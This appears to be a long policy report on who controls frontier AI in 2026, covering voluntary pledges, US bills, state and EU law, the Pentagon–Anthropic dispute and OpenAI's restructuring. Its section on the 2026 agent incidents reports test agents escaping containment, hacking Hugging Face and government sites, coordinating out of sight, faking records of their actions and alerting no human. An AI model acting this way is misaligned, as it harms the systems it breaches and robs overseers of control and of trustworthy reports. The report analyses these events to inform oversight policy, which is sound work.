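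Managers may be aware of a risk that their company's public documents don't mention, as Saeri and colleagues accept. The sample also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies when the researchers drew it up in December 2025. The top 100 do include 13 developers of general-purpose AI, among them Meta, Alibaba and Google's parent company. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and two acknowledged misalignment.

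The public therefore learns almost nothing about power concentration from voluntary reporting. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks, and cite a precedent from climate policy. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. Emissions are easier to report than power, because a company can measure them in tonnes. A useful rule for AI might require developers to report facts instead of opinions about risk. These facts could include how much computing power a developer controls, which governments depend on its models, and who can change how the models behave.

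### From market power to political power

None of these figures directly measures how much control the public has. Market data show that a few companies dominate chips, computing power and business sales, and campaign filings show that people connected with AI companies spent tens of millions of dollars on one election. The conclusion that democracy is losing control also depends on whether the companies turn their market position into influence over the law, and whether voters are unable to reverse the result.

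The first of these additions is plausible but unproven. There is some evidence against the second, at least for now. Stan reports that on the day South Carolina rejected the general-election candidate on whom the AI industry had spent the most, voters across the country rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These votes show that the public can still stop a building project, though none was about training or releasing frontier models.

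Some market positions are more secure than others. Google's share of business spending on APIs fell from 21% to 9% in a year, so today's leaders in that market could lose their position by the next election. TSMC and the five largest owners of computing power would be much harder to displace, because factories and data centres take years and many billions of dollars to build.

Concentration in those two layers could help the public. A government can inspect five large chip owners more easily than 5,000 small ones, and it can restrict exports of AI chips because so few companies make them. But this advantage goes mainly to the governments with authority over those companies, especially the US government. A voter in Kenya or Brazil has no say over TSMC, Nvidia or Google, and little over the officials who regulate them.

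## Case reports on voluntary pledges and binding law

In 2026, the US federal government mostly accepted AI companies' promises, while a few American states and the European Union relied on binding law. How much control each approach gives the public depends on who sets the safety standard, who sees the evidence, who can stop a release, and what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

These questions became urgent that summer, when AI agents escaped from their tests and the people affected often heard about it weeks later.

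### The agent incidents of 2026

On 26 May, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the barrier between them and the internet. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the company let the tests continue. In July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. They belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that coordinated through a message board they had improvised on OpenAI's infrastructure. Some agents faked records of their actions, and none alerted a human. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, described these events in a letter to Sam Altman, drawing on reports by OpenAI and outside investigators.

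Much of the information came out late or from somebody else:

- Hugging Face reported the attack first, and OpenAI's account followed five days later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July commentary cross-posted from the Canary Institute.
- On 28 July, an executive at Modal Labs confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also hacked one of its customers. OpenAI was then seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).
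- On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that revealed a breach of an account at another, unnamed service. It also showed that the company had missed several warning signs, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- In September, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which a swarm of its agents hijacked the site.

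An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. The company found no sign that they had reached anything private. Transluce, an independent research lab, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. It also found rogue activity on sites belonging to other federal departments and five states, though it could not clearly trace all of this to OpenAI (ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged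 with US government websites* (2026)). Altman acknowledged that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026).

OpenAI said nothing about some incidents and did not know about others, including those on US government sites. A duty to report these would not have helped until somebody noticed them. Transluce found its evidence on the open web, which suggests that outside investigators can do useful work even without access to a company's systems.

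Investigators can do more with access, but the company decides how much they get. OpenAI gave the investigators six days of supervised access, limited to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not examine what its agents had done in May. Casar, a member of Congress, asked whether the company had told law enforcement or any government agency about the attack, and the company named none in its reply. He demanded full answers by 15 September, but an individual member cannot compel a company to give them. Casar could ask questions and pass judgement, but he could not impose the consequences that Bovens includes in his definition of accountability.

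A reporting deadline might have helped in June. If the law had treated the alert of 27 June as a reportable incident, the 72-hour deadline in the leading House bill would have made the report due by 30 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, which would have made it due by 12 July. But the definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so California's deadline might never have applied.

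Companies have a reason to delay public disclosure, because announcing a weakness before it is repaired can help other attackers. A prompt confidential report to a regulator, followed by a public report after the repair, would solve most of this problem. Much the same rule would therefore serve both public oversight and safety from misaligned AI.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

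Four days after the disclosure about federal websites, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. As Mascellino reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

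1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives reports from the staff and both sets of auditors.

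The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Their auditors and directors see the evidence, and the companies alone decide whether to release a model. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditors' findings or tell a government about an incident. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord could still improve safety. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity in June, but the company failed to act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the first hacks and that executives had dismissed them. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team could have overruled those executives. However,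 directors mainly answer to the company's owners, who may lose money from a delay.

The administration's rival priorities were growth and American dominance in AI. The same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the accord as a success in itself, while Amodei called it only "a start". In June, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, had made a similar objection to the voluntary testing framework. He called it a step in the right direction but said the government must be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk to national security, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

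It was possible to serve both aims. The accord itself mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Since the companies had already promised to adopt the layers, a law requiring them should have delayed releases very little, and it could have given a regulator the audit reports and the power to impose fines. The main objection is that companies may promise less if a court can hold them to it, but that also suggests that promises nobody can enforce are worth little.

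### The Federal Trade Commission and the companies' own regulator

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was already investigating some of the signatories. It had opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI's potential harms to consumers a few weeks before the signing. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing and made the inquiry public the next morning. Days later, Trump appointed him to a "Super Intelligence Force" that manages the government's relations with the companies the FTC is investigating.

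Austin (2026) suspects, in the opinion article *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, that the FTC's inquiry could be used to threaten companies that slow down. Trump had warned that any firm attempting a slowdown would face "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power", and an FTC official said the country needed to win the race. There is no public evidence that the FTC has used the inquiry this way, and consumer harms are a legitimate subject for it. But in June the Supreme Court ended legal protections against removing agency officials, which gave the president more power over the FTC's leaders.

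The inquiry has an advantage over the accord because the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents. Whether the public benefits depends on what the agency publishes. The FTC could also examine consumer harms in detail but learn little about a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

Under antitrust law, an agreement between rivals to delay their models could count as an agreement to restrict supply. The companies have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety. Austin thinks the accord's promise of regular meetings looks like an informal waiver, which leaves the administration free to prosecute only the cooperation it dislikes. Congress could remove much of that discretion by exempting specified safety work, such as sharing test results, if the companies keep a public record of it.

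OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a lab-funded body that would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. FINRA is a private body, but almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong to it. It can fine or expel members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

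The planned Standards Authority would have the industry's expertise, but no public agency would oversee it. Austin argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it. Without such an agency, nobody outside the industry could strengthen a weak standard or object if members agreed on tests that a smaller rival could not afford. A company unhappy with a strict standard could also leave, since no law requires it to stay.

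The comparison with FINRA suggests a compromise. The companies could draft the technical tests, which change too quickly for a legislature to keep up with, while a public agency approved them and made membership compulsory. This would preserve much of the speed the companies want, but it would require Congress to pass a law.

### The House and Senate bills

The most developed proposal in Congress came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July, two days after news of the Hugging Face attack began to dominate the debate, they and four colleagues introduced the draft's core as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act.

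| Provision | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers it covers | Two groups, defined by revenue | Three groups, defined by computing power, revenue and spending |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary |
| State laws it overrides | Rules on developing models, for three years | Rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
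| Whistleblower protection | Strong | None |

Under the July bill, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual independent audit. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would need a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the absence of a minimum revenue for the lowest group, because the June draft could have left out a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell.

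The bill's definition of an incident would probably have covered the events of the summer. Developers would have to report a loss of control, or a model that deceived them to get around their controls, even if nobody was hurt. Companies might then train models to hide escapes rather than to avoid attempting them, since either would reduce the number of reports. Outside audits would still be necessary for this reason.

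The power to stop a model is much narrower. The Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use only after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The developer could get a rapid hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. A developer that defied the order could be fined up to $10 million for each day of violation.

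No other federal official, not even the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Had this rule applied in June, when the Commerce Department secretly restricted Anthropic, officials might have had to show that a weakness in the model's safeguards put at least 50 lives at imminent risk, or else rely on other grounds, such as export control. The limits protect companies and users from arbitrary orders, but they could leave officials unable to act. The attack on Hugging Face, which Altman considers the most severe event so far, did not come close to the bill's threshold.

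*Congress moves at tech pace* also identifies weaknesses in how the bill would hold officials and developers to account. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the new under secretary in charge, without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and the bill provides no money for the job. Officials could receive reports but could not demand documents or issue subpoenas. Only the outside organisations that assess the five or so largest developers would have to refer an emergency to the Secretary, and he would not have to act on it. Employees could use the bill's confidential reporting channel, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for doing so.

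A precedent in cybersecurity shows why a board needs its own legal basis. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, carried out a well-regarded investigation of an intrusion into Microsoft's systems, but it existed only under an executive order and could not issue subpoenas. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo during another investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents, has lasted about sixty years because Congress wrote its duties into law.

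The bill's sponsors wanted safety rules that did not harm innovation or America's lead. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Dividing developers into groups is a sensible way to serve both aims, because the heaviest duties fall on companies that can easily afford them. Adding subpoenas and whistleblower protection would not delay any releases.

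After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models and get the bill through a committee in September (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The Senate had its own proposals, including the September draft that Stan describes, which would also override state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who favours light regulation as a way to compete with China, blocked another bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models, compared with 30 days under the voluntary federal framework.

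By early December, Congress had not enacted a federal standard, and the White House's (2026) national policy framework was still only a proposal. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) says could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could veto a law, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, but he cannot veto a committee's subpoena. If a committee takes up Casar's questions in January, OpenAI will find it much harder to leave them unanswered.

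### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws and let evaluators work without a licence. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

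The thresholds in Anthropic's draft are almost the same as those in the FRONTIER Act, so the main difference is when the government has to justify stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision at a hearing afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a judge first. If a model was already spreading across outside systems, even a week in court could be too long. But a judge might have spared Anthropic's customers the two weeks or so they spent without the newest models after the secret order of June.

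Officials would avoid most of this conflict by issuing short emergency orders that expired unless a court confirmed them. For example, they could stop a model for five days while a judge examined classified evidence in private. The judge would need technical advice from someone who worked for neither the company nor the agency that issued the order.

The draft also seems weaker than Amodei's public position, which uses aircraft certification as its model. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft without proving that a crash is imminent. Critics can reasonably ask why Anthropic proposed such a high threshold in private.

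When critics objected to how the draft treated state laws, Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. That answers only part of the complaint, because clearer wording on state laws would not change the threshold for stopping a model. Companies often draft legislation, and a developer's expertise can improve it, but voters learned what one of the most powerful AI companies was asking for only because somebody leaked the draft.

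### State laws and the argument over pre-emption

California and New York were among the first states to regulate frontier models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates a state office to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

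Neither law lets officials stop a release because a model is too dangerous. Stronger versions of both had failed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state's governor negotiated the ban's removal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills with foreign and voluntary rules up to June 2026, found more broadly that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies were already doing became law.

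A state law that copies industry practice still has a purpose, because it stops companies from quietly abandoning the practice when it becomes expensive. But it mostly holds companies to standards they wrote themselves, which is a reason not to exaggerate how much control state laws give the public.

The case for pre-emption is that a frontier model is the same product in every state, so 50 sets of rules would waste money without making it safer. Obernolte and his co-sponsors want uniform standards for this reason. Small developers may suffer most from conflicting laws because they have fewer lawyers. There is also a democratic argument for a national rule, because California's law affects products used by Texans, who do not vote there.

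There is some evidence for such a patchwork. Built In reports that 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2025, but most of these laws are not about the safety of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors named only three state laws that it would override: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Complying with three partly overlapping laws is an inconvenience for companies that spend billions of dollars on training, but it is hardly a reason to leave frontier models without rules.

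The case for keeping state laws is that federal officials can fail, lose interest, or use their powers for political ends. A state attorney general from another party can sue without the president's permission. States can also try out different rules, and Congress can borrow the ones that work. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline is the same as New York's.

The June draft shows how hard it is to satisfy both sides. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and overridden a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data. Industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too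 little about the dangers of advanced AI.

LawAI, a legal research group, saw the draft as a genuine compromise. Obernolte had supported a 2025 proposal to suspend most state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place, but had now accepted substantial federal duties. LawAI still opposed passing the draft as it stood, but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

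The FRONTIER Act moved in that direction. It would let states keep regulating how companies use AI, and it exempts state procurement and laws that protect children. But if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, perhaps because they compel companies to speak, nothing in the bill would restore the state laws it had overridden. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that adding one sentence to the bill could fix this.

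Congress could go further and let state laws lapse only after the federal regulator has funding and staff and has completed its first audits. That would avoid a gap like the one that followed the Supreme Court's 1886 ruling on railroads. Developers would have to obey several laws for perhaps two more years, but could then have the single standard they want. A federal minimum that states could exceed would protect the public more, but it would not give companies uniform rules.

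### The EU AI Act and its delays

The EU AI Act, which came into force in 2024, gives a public authority far more power than any American law on frontier models. The European Union's legislators set the basic duties, and independent experts consulted companies and others to write a code of practice with the technical detail. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, but the Act also binds developers that don't sign the code, such as Meta, which refused in 2025.

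The table compares the instruments, of which only SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act are law.

| Instrument | Who sets the standard | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a release | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies | Auditors and the company's board | The company | Its reputation |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Its member companies | The authority | No public body | No public penalty |
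| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Congress sets duties, and developers write safety frameworks | Auditors, officials and, in part, the public | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order |
| SB 53 | Developers write frameworks that the law requires | The public sees frameworks, and the state receives incident reports | No state official | Up to $1 million per violation |
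| RAISE Act | Developers write frameworks that the law requires | The public sees frameworks, and the state receives incident reports | No state official | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators, with detail in the code of practice | The AI Office and its evaluators | The European Commission | Up to 3% of global turnover |

For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same developer would have to defy an order for 60 days to owe that much. California's $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of the developer's turnover, so the publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

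European law has been vulnerable to delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause to the EU's AI rules. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, as part of a package to simplify digital regulation. The rules had been due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, they would apply by December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

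The Commission justified the delay partly by the need to make European companies more competitive. It also had a practical reason, since the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready, and companies could hardly be blamed for failing to meet them.

But the delay affected present harms much more than control over frontier models. The AI Office received its powers over the developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, as planned. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm has to wait up to 16 months longer for the Act's protections, even though companies could have met some of the duties without new standards. The EU could, for instance, have kept the original deadline for telling people that a high-risk system was helping to decide about them, and postponed only the detailed technical requirements. That would have given companies more time for the expensive part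 while at least letting applicants know that there was a decision to challenge.

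## Case reports on companies and governments contesting control

When no law establishes who controls AI, companies and governments fight over it directly, and the public may not benefit, whichever side wins. Three recent cases show this: the Pentagon's attempt to make Anthropic drop limits on military use of its model Claude, OpenAI's conversion from a business controlled by a nonprofit into a more ordinary company, and Anthropic's decision to keep its Mythos model from the general public.

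### The Pentagon's ultimatum

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

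In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

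On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The company told the court that these measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

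### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" an information technology product |
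| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance", and Pentagon official Emil Michael had complained in his risk memo that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin doubted that he would have written this to a company he thought might sabotage the military.

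The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Section 3252 required him to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. His identical letters to the relevant committees did not contain that explanation. Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

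A week later, Michael said Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force, so he was not necessarily defying Lin. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court had refused in April to suspend that designation, after weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference during "an active military conflict".

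The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute about an overseas operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it.

The California order gives details that weaken this evidence. In one case, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. But the majority answered this last point by arguing that the military would need new versions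 and that Anthropic decides how to train them.

The appeals court held that the 2018 law did not require a hostile motive. The majority wrote that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the rulings are compatible on what the two statutes mean. The rulings conflict more on why officials acted. Lin found that officials were punishing public criticism, whereas the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

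Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law was aimed at people who secretly subvert a product, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) shares that worry in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, though it supported Anthropic in court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own statements point to different threats.

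On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the judges would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, so Anthropic's win in California has not restored its place as a military supplier.

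### Who should set the limits on military AI?

The Pentagon has a strong democratic argument. Voters choose the president, and Congress funds the armed forces and can investigate them, but the public cannot elect or dismiss Amodei. A supplier that decides which lawful operations its product can be used for is making defence policy without being accountable for it. Anthropic's two limits may be wise, but the next supplier might refuse to help defend an ally its owners dislike. Commanders also need to know in advance that their tools will work. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit, which would be a terrible way to run a war. Republicans in the philosophical sense would add that a company's veto is arbitrary power even when the company uses it well.

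The opposing argument is that the Pentagon, in asking for "lawful" use, wanted permission to do everything legislators had not yet forbidden with a technology they had barely considered. For example, federal agencies can buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed profile of almost everyone. A shortage of analysts used to limit such surveillance even where the law did not. If AI removes that limit, a supplier's refusal becomes one of the few checks left, much like a soldier's refusal to take part in a coup. An executive branch that can ruin any company for refusing, or for explaining its refusal in public, removes this check. It also discourages the debate that might lead Congress to act, and voters cannot easily correct surveillance they do not know about.

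These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The first shows that the Pentagon should be free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. Anthropic accepted this, and its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But elected officials don't also need the power to stop a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude to do its accounts.

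It is harder to say whether the Pentagon should be able to keep Claude out of software that other contractors build for the military. It has a legitimate interest in doing so, because a restriction inside one component could make a whole system fail. But the majority's reading of the supply-chain security law has no obvious limit. Many software suppliers restrict how customers may use their products, so this reading could give the defence secretary leverage over the terms of almost any of them.

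Congress could have settled most of the dispute before it began. It could have required a human decision before any use of lethal force, or authorised fully autonomous weapons under stated conditions. Instead, the main American rules on such weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite. Congress could also have required a warrant for data that agencies buy, but a bill to do this passed only the House in 2024. Such laws would have made "all lawful uses" a much safer phrase and given Anthropic less reason to write its own limits.

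Legislators could also have written "an adversary" instead of "any person" in the 2018 law, which would probably have excluded Anthropic. Committees could have demanded the explanation missing from Hegseth's letters, but Lin noted in the order that Congress did not ask for more information. Both sides claimed to defend democratic values, but Congress, which is supposed to write the rules, left the decision to an official, a company and the courts.

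### OpenAI's restructuring

Elected officials had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because its founders had set it up as a charity in 2015. The charity's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, controlled by the charity, that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed ending the charity's control and turning the arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit with a stated public purpose.

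OpenAI said it needed to restructure to raise capital. Investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could cut its planned $30 billion investment by $10 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, had powers over the charity that they would not have had over an ordinary company. The law requires a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose. Since a charity has no shareholders to protect that purpose, the attorney general protects it on the public's behalf. The attorney general can investigate the charity or sue to stop it from giving up its assets for too little money. Ordinary citizens usually cannot sue. Both attorneys general, Kathleen Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California, were elected.

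In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the charity's control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, when the attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. The main conditions were:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
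- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to how the company is governed.

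These conditions are stronger than the White House accord of September 2026, because an attorney general could go to court to enforce them. They also create a power to stop a release, which California's SB 53 does not. But the people who hold that power answer to the foundation, and nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The conditions required only two directors, including the committee's chair, to sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this.

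A coalition of California charities had asked Bonta to move OpenAI's charitable assets to a separate foundation that the company did not control. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter from a group that included former OpenAI employees, urged both attorneys general to preserve the charity's control and the cap on returns. The charity kept control, at least formally, but the cap was removed. Under the old structure, the charity was entitled to whatever the company earned beyond the cap. It now has its shares and a right to more if the company's value rises enormously. If AI becomes as profitable as OpenAI hopes, investors will keep much more of the money than they would have under the old structure.

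The escapes of OpenAI's agents in 2026 severely tested the safety conditions. The committee's power to halt a release helped little because the agents escaped during testing. The committee could have required precautions during development, but the conditions do not require it to publish its decisions, so outsiders have no routine way to learn whether it saw the security alerts that came before the attack on Hugging Face, or whether it influenced the company's later decision to pause some training. Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings could ask on the public's behalf. If the committee had to publish a summary each time it demanded a change or declined to, voters could judge whether the conditions work and whether the attorneys general are enforcing them.

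### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, while suing the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. If anyone could use Mythos, attackers might exploit such flaws before defenders repaired them. Anthropic therefore limited access to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

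Even a short head start helps defenders repair software, which is a good reason for a delay. But Anthropic chose the recipients, and a hospital or small software company left off the list had no right to a place, an explanation or an appeal. Two of the partners, Amazon and Google, were also major investors in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. This does not show that Anthropic favoured them, since a programme to protect the world's software could hardly leave them out. But their competitors had only Anthropic's word that it chose on security grounds.

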